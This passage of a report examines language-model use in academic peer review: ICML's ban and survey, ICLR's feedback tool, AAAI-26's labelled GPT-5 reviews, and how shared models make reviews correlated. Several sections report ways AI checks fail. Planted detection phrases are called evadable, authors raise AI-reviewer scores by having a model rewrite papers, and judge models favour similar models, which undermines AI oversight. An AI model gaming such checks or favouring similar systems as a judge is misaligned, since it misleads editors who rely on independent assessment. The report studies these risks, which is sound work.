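Polishing does not fully explain the figures either. Pangram classes each review as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, and the figures in the table combine the last two. In tests by Saha and colleagues, it classed about three quarters of the polished reviews as human-written. If every reviewer under the ban had only polished their text in the same careful way, Pangram would have flagged about a quarter of the reviews. It flagged about half, which suggests that many reviewers let a model do more,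 such as expand their notes.

Some reviewers may have submitted model text while believing they were following the rule. The ban exempted grammar checkers, some of which now rewrite whole sentences with a language model. A reviewer who accepted these changes could truthfully deny having used ChatGPT. This might help explain why, among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classed only 59.0% of reviews as human-written.

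The rest of the difference probably comes from people who did not answer the survey or did not answer it honestly. More than nine in ten of those under the ban did not respond, and they may have used models more than the respondents did. Some respondents may also have falsely denied using models, since ICML had just rejected 497 papers over this offence. The promise of anonymity may not have reassured people whose own papers had been narrowly accepted.

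The ban cut the share of reviewers who used a model by three quarters according to the survey, but it cut the share of reviews with model text by one fifth according to Pangram. These figures could both be partly right, since the ban may have stopped many reviewers from asking a model about the paper but had less effect on how they wrote. The survey probably overstates the effect, though, because reviewers under the ban may have been reluctant to admit using a model.

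Well over a fifth of all reviewers under the ban probably used a model for something. How many of them delegated their judgment is unknown. The best clue is that 14.8% of reviewers under the permissive rule admitted asking a model for strengths and weaknesses, but reviewers under the ban may have done so more or less often.

### Reviewers' views on enforcement

Respondents had little faith in any rule about particular uses. Several praised the planted phrases but called the method "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could evade it. Many wanted conferences to punish bad reviews and stop policing how people wrote them. Respondents also often proposed an official model that would log what reviewers asked it.

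Some respondents drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of enforcement. A few argued that people stretch any permission, so only a total ban makes sense, even if some will break it. Others thought an unenforceable ban just puts honest reviewers at a disadvantage. The survey partly supports both views. More than a third of reviewers under the permissive rule went beyond what it allowed, while most of those under the ban said they had obeyed it and given up tools that many of their colleagues were using.

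When asked what reviewers should be allowed to do if everyone obeyed the rules, almost all respondents accepted some use of a model (at most 6.7% of any group wanted none), but far fewer supported letting a model draft a review or judge a paper's originality. A small majority (53.9%) supported trying out clearly labelled machine reviews alongside human ones, though most of those in favour wanted authors to be able to choose.

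### Surveys beyond machine learning

The ICML respondents work on machine learning, so they might use language models more than other scientists do. The best-known survey of other fields is by Frontiers, a publisher of scientific journals, which questioned 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. According to its announcement, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), 53% of reviewers were using AI tools. A second Frontiers article, *AI in peer review* (2025), describes the same 53% as having tried AI during peer review.

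The Frontiers figure is very close to the 50.5% of reviewers at ICML, but the match is largely a coincidence. The ICML figure covers one round of reviewing and averages two groups with very different rules. It might have been nearer 90% if the conference had put everyone under the permissive rule. The Frontiers figure covers many journals and includes anyone who had ever tried AI for a review.

NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) presents the 53% as a sharp rise from 24% in 2024, apparently because of a misreading. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that nearly one in four researchers had increased their use during the previous year, which doesn't measure how many used AI in 2024.

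TecnoAndroid reports that 59% of the researchers who used AI in reviewing used it to write their reports, often against the rules. That would be about 31% of everyone in the survey. But "writing" seems to include both drafting and polishing, which the ICML survey asked about separately, so we can't tell from this figure how many people delegated their assessment. According to *AI in peer review*, around 19% used AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument. At ICML a year later, 40.7% of reviewers under the permissive rule had used a model to check technical correctness. Machine learning researchers may trust the models more, and the models had also become better at mathematics by then.

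The overall percentage depends heavily on where the respondents were based. NISO reports that 77% of researchers in China used AI for reviewing, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. Frontiers also has an interest in the subject, since it uses its own AI assistant in its journals and argues in the announcement that reviewers could do much more with AI.

A second publisher's survey from the same summer found lower use. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) asked 30,570 people who had recently written or reviewed for its physical science journals, and 348 (just over 1%) responded. InPublishing reports that 32% of respondents had used generative AI in reviewing. About 21% had used it purely to improve the flow and grammar of their text, 13% to digest or summarise the article, and 2% to write a review for them.

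The IOP Publishing respondents were stricter about reviews of their own work, with 57% saying they would be unhappy if reviewers used AI to write reports on a paper they had co-authored.

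## Open use of language models in reviewing: ICLR 2025 and AAAI-26

A conference can supply a language model itself instead of trying to stop reviewers from using one, and two large conferences have done so. In autumn 2024, ICLR 2025 sent reviewers private, model-written suggestions for improving the reviews they had just written. A year later AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave each paper an extra review and told everyone that a model had written it. Many participants found the help useful, but neither conference could show that its decisions improved or that reviewers stopped using other models in secret.

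### How ICLR's tool commented on reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the ICLR system. The system checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Its designers did not want it to add its own criticisms.

The system waited an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, so that the reviewer could fix small slips first. It then passed the review and the text of the paper, but not the reviewer's scores, through Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, in five roles:

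1. Two "actors" separately drafted comments on the review.
2. An "aggregator" merged their lists.
3. A "critic" checked the comments for accuracy and clarity, and removed trivial ones.
4. A "formatter" set each remaining comment beside the passage it concerned.

Before sending feedback, the system ran four automatic tests to check that it made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. The team had refined its prompts on 50 weak reviews from ICLR 2024 until the feedback on all of them passed.

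None of the four tests checked whether a comment was right about the paper. For that, the system relied on the critic and on a requirement that the model quote the paper whenever it claimed a reviewer had missed something. Because of this requirement, the system seldom pointed out misunderstandings and mostly asked reviewers to be more specific.

One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. The system replied that the paper appeared to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question was more precise, but the reviewer had apparently overlooked the original results, and the authors now had another experiment to consider. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only one kind of visual task. The system proposed two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into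 the review unchanged.

### What the suggestions changed

Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which the system would comment on none, half or all of the reviews. They selected 22,467 reviews for feedback this way and kept 22,364 as controls. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback. The system classified another 2,692 as needing none, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

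Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the controls. This difference of 17 percentage points slightly overstates the tool's effect, because the first group excludes reviews that needed no feedback and the second includes them. The 5,031 revised reviews were 22.4% of all those selected for feedback, so being selected raised the revision rate by at least 13 points.

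Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Thakkar and colleagues also report an increase of 80 words, but only among reviewers who revised after feedback. These reviewers chose to revise, and people who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to do so.

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and judged the revised version more informative 89% of the time. However, these reviews all came from people who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted fewer than one in five of the 69,836 suggestions. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote the suggestions, also counted how many were adopted.

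Authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviews selected for feedback, and the reviewers' own replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, though a longer reply may also mean that the reviewer asked for more.

ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect on acceptance.

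The organisers provided this help openly to reviewers, but only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions. About 4,500 reviews, a tenth of all those at ICLR 2025, included at least one suggestion, and neither authors nor area chairs could tell which ones. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in model-assisted reviews at ICLR between 2024 and 2025, but some of the model text may have come from the conference's own tool.

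### Reviewers' reactions

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the suggestions and interviewed nine of them. More than half of the 51 had revised a review, about twice the share in the trial, so they were probably more receptive than most. Even so, they gave the suggestions lukewarm ratings of 4.5 for relevance and 4.2 for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the usefulness rating was not significantly different from a neutral 4.

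Kim and colleagues say the follow-up revealed a tension between efficiency and concerns about fairness and accountability. The survey found no evidence that the tool made reviewers feel less accountable, and one reviewer described making "some language changes, but not my decisions". Reviewers generally welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

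Both concerns have some basis in the design. Reviewers remained answerable for questions a model had written, even if they pasted them in without much thought. Random assignment determined which authors' reviewers got help, although this is hard to avoid in a trial.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have trusted the tool less, or written reviews that needed less work. Other reviewers who did not revise said that the suggestions were redundant or concerned only the wording, and one admitted that laziness might have been the reason.

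### A labelled machine review for every AAAI paper

AAAI-26 went further and had a model assess the papers themselves. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who ran the pilot, report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one AI review. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, and OpenAI donated the credits to cover the cost.

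The system gave the model each paper as both a PDF and converted text, because in early tests the model misread equations and tables when given only the PDF. The model then examined the paper in five stages: its central argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related published work. Finally, it drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

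A second OpenAI model looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

The AI reviews contained no scores and no recommendation to accept or reject. This avoided a known weakness, since GPT-4o gave almost every ICLR paper a score between 6 and 7 when Sharma and colleagues tested it. AAAI also kept at least two human reviews for each paper. Senior committee members read all the reviews and decided which papers advanced to a second phase, where more people reviewed them and authors could reply. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase could not point out mistakes in the AI or human reviews before the decision.

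### What participants said, and what went wrong

Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires. In each one, they rated their agreement with statements about a single review on a scale from −2 to 2. The table compares the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

| Statement about the review | Which did better | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
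| It raised points I had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| It suggested useful improvements to the presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| It suggested useful improvements to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
| It was thorough | AI | 0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| It made technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

These averages combine ratings from two groups in different proportions. Committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews. If authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 1, AI reviews would lead by nearly 0.4 points even though nobody preferred them. Biswas and colleagues also compared ratings within each group and found a stronger preference for AI reviews among authors than among committee members. The preference is probably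 real, but the combined figures may exaggerate it.

The respondents were also volunteers who knew which reviews a model had written, and nobody checked whether the errors they said it found were real.

Of the respondents, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to test whether the reviews affected decisions.

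In written comments, respondents complained most often that the model judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misread content and a shallow grasp of particular fields. The model made mistakes with some equations and tables despite the converted text.

Invented references were rare. The team ran the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews through GPTZero's citation checker, which marked ten as fake or uncertain. All ten works existed, though the model had given the wrong venue for one. This check did not cover whether the cited works supported the model's points.

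### What declared use changes

An area chair who knows that a model wrote a review can discount its complaints about minor issues and ask a person to judge the paper's importance. Authors can also consider the source when deciding which criticisms to take seriously. If a reviewer covertly delegates the review to a model, readers will give the same text the weight of an expert's opinion.

Organisers can also test a single known system by planting mistakes in published papers, as the AAAI team did after its reviews had gone out. They cannot do this for models that reviewers choose privately. Reviewers at ICML 2026 told Kim and colleagues that they had used free, paid and university versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others, and each wrote their own prompts.

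Authors can also tailor their papers more easily to a known system. AAAI withheld its exact prompts for this reason, while ICLR's organisers published theirs. Withholding the prompts makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Finally, when the AI review is separate, the reviewer is still supposed to write their own assessment, and the area chair can compare the two.

### What it leaves unsolved

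A reviewer who sees the supplied review before finishing their own may adopt its opinions. Schroeder and colleagues found that paid annotators were about twice as likely to choose GPT-4's labels when they could see them. Expert reviewers may be less influenced, but the AAAI pilot did not measure this.

Some organisers avoid the problem by keeping the model's output away from reviewers. According to Kim and colleagues, EMNLP 2026 shows experimental AI reviews only to authors, and only after they have replied to the human reviews. NeurIPS offers authors feedback from a Google tool and does not let reviewers or area chairs see it.

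Reviewers can also consult another model without telling anyone. Verma points out that the AAAI report "says nothing of the human reviewers" and their own possible use of AI. If the official AI review and one human review both complain that a paper lacks an important comparison, the area chair will reasonably assume that an expert has confirmed the AI's concern. But if the reviewer secretly got the complaint from GPT-5, the area chair has counted one model's opinion twice.

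### A logged model from the conference

Many respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to provide an approved model that records what reviewers ask it. Kim and colleagues support exploring the idea because it would give everyone equal access, protect unpublished papers and show how reviewers use a model.

NeurIPS is testing such a tool in 2026, with reviewers and authors who agree to take part. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns the reviewer to work without a model, use one freely or use one with structured guidance. The system logs every exchange under a random code instead of a name, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition applied.

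Reviewers are randomly assigned separately for each paper, so the same person may review one paper with a model and another without. Researchers could use this to distinguish the model's effect from the habits of people who choose to use one, which the ICLR studies could not do. But someone assigned to review without the model could still use a chatbot elsewhere, which the logs would not record.

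The same weakness would affect a permanent service. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that supplying a tool does not ensure that reviewers will use only that one, and cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial product to the ones their organisation had approved. A reviewer who wants a model to write the whole review has a reason to avoid the supplied tool, because it keeps a record.

They also suggest a form on which reviewers describe how they used a model, for example to check a theorem. They want reviewers to feel able to admit this without stigma. ICLR's stricter rule for 2027 requires reviewers who declare using a model to hand over their original text. This gives organisers better evidence, but it also gives reviewers more reason not to declare their use.

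### Penalties and bans

The ICML respondents who wanted conferences to punish bad reviews, regardless of how they were written, proposed rejecting the reviewer's own papers or barring the reviewer for several years. This approach requires no detector and treats careless reviews the same whether a person or a machine wrote them.

It works best for faults that anyone can verify, such as false claims about what a paper contains. It would probably not catch a fluent review whose opinions are plausible but not the reviewer's own. Missing an important error would also be a poor basis for punishment, since nearly all human reviewers missed the planted flaw in the earlier conference experiment.

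Some people also object to delegating judgment even when the review is good. Among those who told Kim and colleagues why they had not used a model, 11.8% of reviewers and 22.0% of area chairs said that peers should do the reviewing, regardless of what models could do.

That view favours a ban, and bans are still common. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 111 conferences and journals in May 2026. Of 63 AI conferences, 13 prohibited reviewers from using AI, 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. AAAI was the only one running its own AI reviews. Medical journals were stricter, with 28 of 48 prohibiting reviewers from using AI.

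CVPR, a large computer vision conference, banned language models in 2025 even for translating a review, according to Chen and colleagues. Some ICML respondents also saw a total ban as the only defensible rule, but critics argue that bans mainly encourage people to hide their use of the models. Kim and colleagues conclude that clear guidance, lighter workloads and better rewards may achieve more than strict rules that organisers cannot enforce.

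### The split over AI reviews at ICML

The ICML survey also asked whether the conference should consider a pilot like AAAI's, with labelled AI reviews as an extra input at the first stage. Of 1,457 respondents, 53.9% supported some kind of pilot, 29.9% opposed AI reviews and 16.1% were unsure. (The share of AAAI respondents who found the AI reviews useful was also 53.9%, but only by coincidence.)

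The majority in favour of AI reviews combines supporters of two different proposals. An optional service that authors could request was supported by 31.7% of respondents, while 22.2% wanted AI reviews for every submission, as at AAAI. That is fewer than the 29.9% who wanted none.

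## What happens to a check when the checker relies on the kind of system being checked

A conference assigns several reviewers to a paper because each may notice something the others miss. That benefit shrinks if the reviewers make the same mistakes. When several secretly consult the same chatbot, or chatbots with similar training, the area chair may receive four reviews but only two or three independent opinions. How much this matters depends on whether models' mistakes are more alike than people's, and whether models review well enough to make up for the loss.

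### Four reviewers who share a model

If four reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw in a paper, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. If some of them instead copy their assessment from one model, which also misses 30% of such flaws, those reviewers all catch the flaw or all miss it, so together they provide one check.

| Reviewers who copy the same model | Chance that all four miss the flaw | Flawed papers missed per 1,000 |
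|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0.0081 | 8 |
| Two | 0.027 | 27 |
| Three | 0.09 | 90 |
| All four | 0.3 | 300 |

In this example, delegating does no damage until a second reviewer does it, because the first is the only one on the panel with the model's blind spots.

Real panels would lose less than the table shows, because few reviewers copy everything from a model. Unlike in the example, people's mistakes also aren't independent, because some flaws are hard for everyone to catch. In the experiment with a planted mistake, 78 of 79 human reviews missed it. If reviewers miss easy flaws 10% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, and half of all flaws are hard, they still miss 30% on average. But the chance that all four reviewers miss a flaw rises to 3.1%, nearly four times the figure in the first row. Delegation makes a panel less independent only if it adds to this overlap.

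### How many independent checks a panel is worth

The error correlation *r* describes how far two checkers make the same mistakes on the same items. It is 0 when one checker's mistakes give no clue to the other's, and 1 when the two always err together. If *n* checkers score a paper and every pair has the same error correlation, their average score is as reliable as the average from this many independent checkers:

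*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters around the right value. Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance of a single score by *n*. If the scores' errors have correlation *r*, averaging reduces the variance only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* of that of a single score.

In the example with easy and hard flaws, *r* is about 0.2, so four honest human reviewers are worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or 2.5 independent ones. If shared use of a model raised *r* to 0.5, they would be worth 1.6. Recruiting more reviewers would hardly help, since even a hundred of them would be worth slightly less than two. (The formula applies to average scores. It doesn't give the chance that a whole panel misses a flaw.)

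### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two good checkers often agree because they are both right, so agreement alone is poor evidence of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The study covered more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

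Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Two reviewers may therefore make many of the same mistakes even if one uses Claude and the other uses ChatGPT.

Some of the matching must come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. People fall for tempting options too, but leaderboards record only the models' answers, so the 60% does not show how much more alike models are than people.

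Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. They compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For instance, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would, by chance, both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option another 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The researchers' full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

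Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, since they make fewer mistakes but may share more of those that remain.

Peer review has no answer key, so researchers have to compare opinions. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI agent's reviews of the ICLR 2026 papers with the reviews people submitted. It describes a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much with one another, both about a single paper and across different papers. It also reports that authors could significantly raise their scores from AI reviewers by having a model rewrite the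 paper. When many reviewers share a weakness, authors have more reason to exploit it, because the same trick works on all of them.

Other evidence shows that leading models often disagree when a question calls for judgment. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models had a record of each planted error, and their votes on whether a review had found it correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they had to decide without an answer key whether some other criticism was valid, the correlation fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. These correlations cover correct votes as well as mistaken ones, so they can't replace *r* in the formula. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found that versions of one model can also differ.

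### Whether real reviews have become more alike

*Twice-Told Critiques* matched individual criticisms between reviews and found that the average overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. Overlap is the number of problems that both reviews mention, divided by the number mentioned in the review that lists fewer. Both figures come from reviews at the same stage, while discussion was still open.

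Authors lost less than the near doubling suggests. Each review contained just over seven criticisms, the same as the year before. Three reviews together raised 19.0 different problems, down from 19.9, and a third review raised 5.5 problems that the other two had missed, down from 6.1. More overlap can be good if more reviewers now notice the most important problem.

Overlap also rose between pairs of reviews that a detector had not flagged, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If every pair had changed by that amount, the overall figure would have risen by 3.7 percentage points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, though this breakdown doesn't prove that models caused the rise. Some of the increase among unflagged reviews may come from reviewers who took their criticisms from a chatbot and wrote them up by hand.

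One alternative explanation is that text in a chatbot's style is easier to match. To test this, the study had a model rewrite pairs of human reviews from before ChatGPT while keeping their points. Polishing raised the measured overlap by 0.5 percentage points, and rewriting from an outline raised it by 0.9. Both increases are smaller than the gap of 3.0 to 4.5 points between flagged and unflagged pairs at ICLR, so style explains only part of that gap. The gap was 5.4 points for five journal sources taken together.

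The study itself depends heavily on models. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, extracted and matched the criticisms, and Claude and GPT-6 Astra wrote the study's code and text. Three other models reproduced the direction of the main results, but they could share Luna's errors. The comparison with human labels covered only the extraction.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which used more human judgment, found an even larger difference between people and models. It compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, pairing each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and estimating how many pairs made the same point. About 3% of pairs did when both reviewers were human and 21% when both were AI, although the AI reviewers were models from three different companies. Part of the gap may arise because the models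 could name at most five problems, while people named almost nine on average, and short lists of main points are more likely to overlap.

Replacing one human reviewer with a model reduced variety only slightly. A model raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. Three models together raised 46.3%, so authors who received three AI reviews would have missed more than half of the human criticisms. This fits the pattern in the table of four reviewers, where only the delegations after the first do harm. But when reviewers delegate covertly, an editor can't tell whether a review is the first from a model or the third.

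Delegated reviews can also neglect the same things. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that the editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, found some AI use in more than 30% of reviews, and that those reviews paid more attention to theory and less to data. If two reviewers of the same paper both delegate, mistakes in the data are the ones they are most likely to both miss.

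Designers of automated reviewers can recover some variety by making a system vary its searches and questions on each run. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.31 for such a system, compared with 0.43 for human committees and about 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained specifically to write reviews. A reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to vary a private chatbot's searches and questions in this way.

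Sometimes the duplication is obvious. In November 2026, TecnoAndroid reported that the Italian researchers Giovanni Tripepi, an epidemiologist, and Maria Fusaro, a nephrologist, had received two identical reviews of a paper they had sent to an international journal. Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI, and complained to the editor that reviews must be independent. The editor agreed to disregard both reviews and look for new reviewers.

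Tripepi's explanation is plausible but unproven. Separate chats with a chatbot seldom produce identical text, so if the reviews matched word for word, a clerical error or one person writing under two names could also explain the match. If the reviewers had each reworded the chatbot's answer, the editor would probably have treated the matching criticisms as confirmation.

### How model reviews compare with human ones

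The loss of independence would matter less if models were much better reviewers than people. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted for oral presentation, an honour for the best papers. The researchers chose papers on similar topics, removed the decisions from the files and switched off web search.

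All three models gave higher scores to accepted papers than to rejected ones. The median human score rose from 5.33 for posters to 6.5 for oral presentations, but the models' scores did not distinguish the two. Complaints about missing comparisons with earlier methods were more common in the models' reviews, while complaints about computing costs were more common in the human reviews.

The comparison of scores is biased towards the human reviewers. ICLR used their scores to make its decisions, so the two were bound to match fairly well. Each paper's human score was also an average over several reviewers, which is steadier than a single review from one model. The models' failure to pick out the best papers may still be real, but the size of their disadvantage is uncertain.

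Gemini consistently scored papers higher than the other two models did, giving rejected papers a median of 6 where the others gave 4. An area chair who mistakes a reviewer's private Gemini score for the reviewer's own opinion would therefore think better of a weak paper than if the reviewer had used Claude.

Fichtl and colleagues found a similar mixture of ability and bias in a smaller test on 50 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5 gave an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers, but its scores correlated with theirs at 0.62, so it ranked the papers in a partly similar order. Two openly available models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, gave even higher scores, which had almost no relation to the human ones. GPT-5 raised 46% of the concerns that the study classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones. But its reviews were more than seven times as long as human reviews. When the researchers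 compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 covered about as many of the human reviewers' concerns as another person did.

Models also change their scores when they review the same paper again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), a news report, describes a study by Zongrui Yang and a team at the University of Auckland. The team collected nearly 14,000 model reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs per paper under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the steadiest model, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%.

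Voss treats this as a basic failure, but the scores changed little. For 91.5 to 100% of the papers, depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found modest variation when six models each reviewed ten papers ten times. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a point for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

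Human panels vary a great deal too. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite two NeurIPS experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Because a model's scores vary, two reviewers who use the same model may give slightly different scores and still have the same blind spots. The different scores make their shared dependence on the model harder to notice.

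### When a model is the better reviewer

Delegation can benefit authors and readers even when it makes reviews more alike. If four exhausted reviewers each miss 60% of flaws and work independently, all four will miss a given flaw 13% of the time. If they all copy a model that misses only 10%, the panel misses 10%. But the model has to be much better than the individual reviewers for this to work. To match four independent reviewers who each miss 30%, it would have to miss less than 1%.

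Some current models have an advantage over many human reviewers. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. The table compares models with the human reviewers the scientists rated best and worst for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well-supported |
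|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but raised more points worth an author's time, probably partly because its instructions required quoted evidence for every criticism. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and four fifths of those were correct. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) likewise found that Claude agents and graduate students noticed largely different problems in 72 student projects. The agents were better at finding errors in code and methods, and the students were better at interpreting the statistics. Both studies support adding a model to a human panel, which preserves the human opinions, whereas covert delegation replaces them.

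*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the boldest claim in favor of model reviewers. It used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews. The AI reviews scored better on every measure, invented no sources and contained about a third as many incorrect claims. Unlike most conference reviewers, the human reviewers were paid and had time for the work.

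King and Worthington knew that one model might favour another's writing, so they chose a judge from a different company. They also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked the claims in both kinds of review against the papers. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews. Times Higher Education reports that the AI review won in 87% of the editors' judgments and 100% of the AI judge's.

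If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% is 26 judgments out of 30. If those judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be about 70 to 95%. They probably weren't independent, since three editors who read the same two reviews will often agree for the same reasons. With a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, the formula for independent checks makes the 30 judgments equivalent to 15 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 62 to 96%. The editors' preference for the AI reviews is probably real, but ten pairs can't establish that AI reviews are better in every field, or even in every field that rapidPeer covers.

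Musgrave, who reviews for international relations journals, criticised the paper in a newsletter for drawing a sweeping conclusion from a small and unusual sample. He also objected that the judges had not seen the papers under review, so they may have rewarded reviews that looked good. This objection is strong against the overall rankings but weaker against the separate check of claims. His complaint that nobody tested for a preference for AI style conflicts with the paper's description of its methods. He also argued that a good human reviewer concentrates on the few points that matter, and that scoring reviews against a fixed list of topics favours exhaustive ones.

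Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were machine-written, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Newer models may explain some of the disagreement.

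None of these results shows what happens when everyone uses the same few models. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective consequences, but they warn that AI reviews could push science towards uniform arguments and conclusions. A trial can miss this harm. Kim and colleagues found almost the same scores and decisions under both rules at ICML 2026, but average scores can't show whether reviewers had begun to overlook the same flaws.

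### What concealment adds

An editor who doesn't know that two reviews came from the same model counts that model's opinion twice. If two of four reviewers copy the same model and the other two work alone, the average of the four scores is only as reliable as 2.7 independent opinions. (One of the six pairs of reviewers has an error correlation of 1 and the other five have 0, so the average *r* is 1/6.) Merging the two copies before averaging would raise this to three and reduce the weight of the model's bias from half to a third.

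False confirmation can do more harm than a distorted average. Suppose a reviewer reports a certain error in 70% of the papers that contain it and in 10% of those that don't, and the editor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the paper contains the error. After one report, the chance that the error is real is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. A second, independent report raises it to 98%. If both reviewers copied the report from one model, the chance stays at 87.5%. An editor who rejects the paper because of the error, believing the reports are independent, then has a 12.5% chance of being wrong instead of 2%, which is about six times as high.

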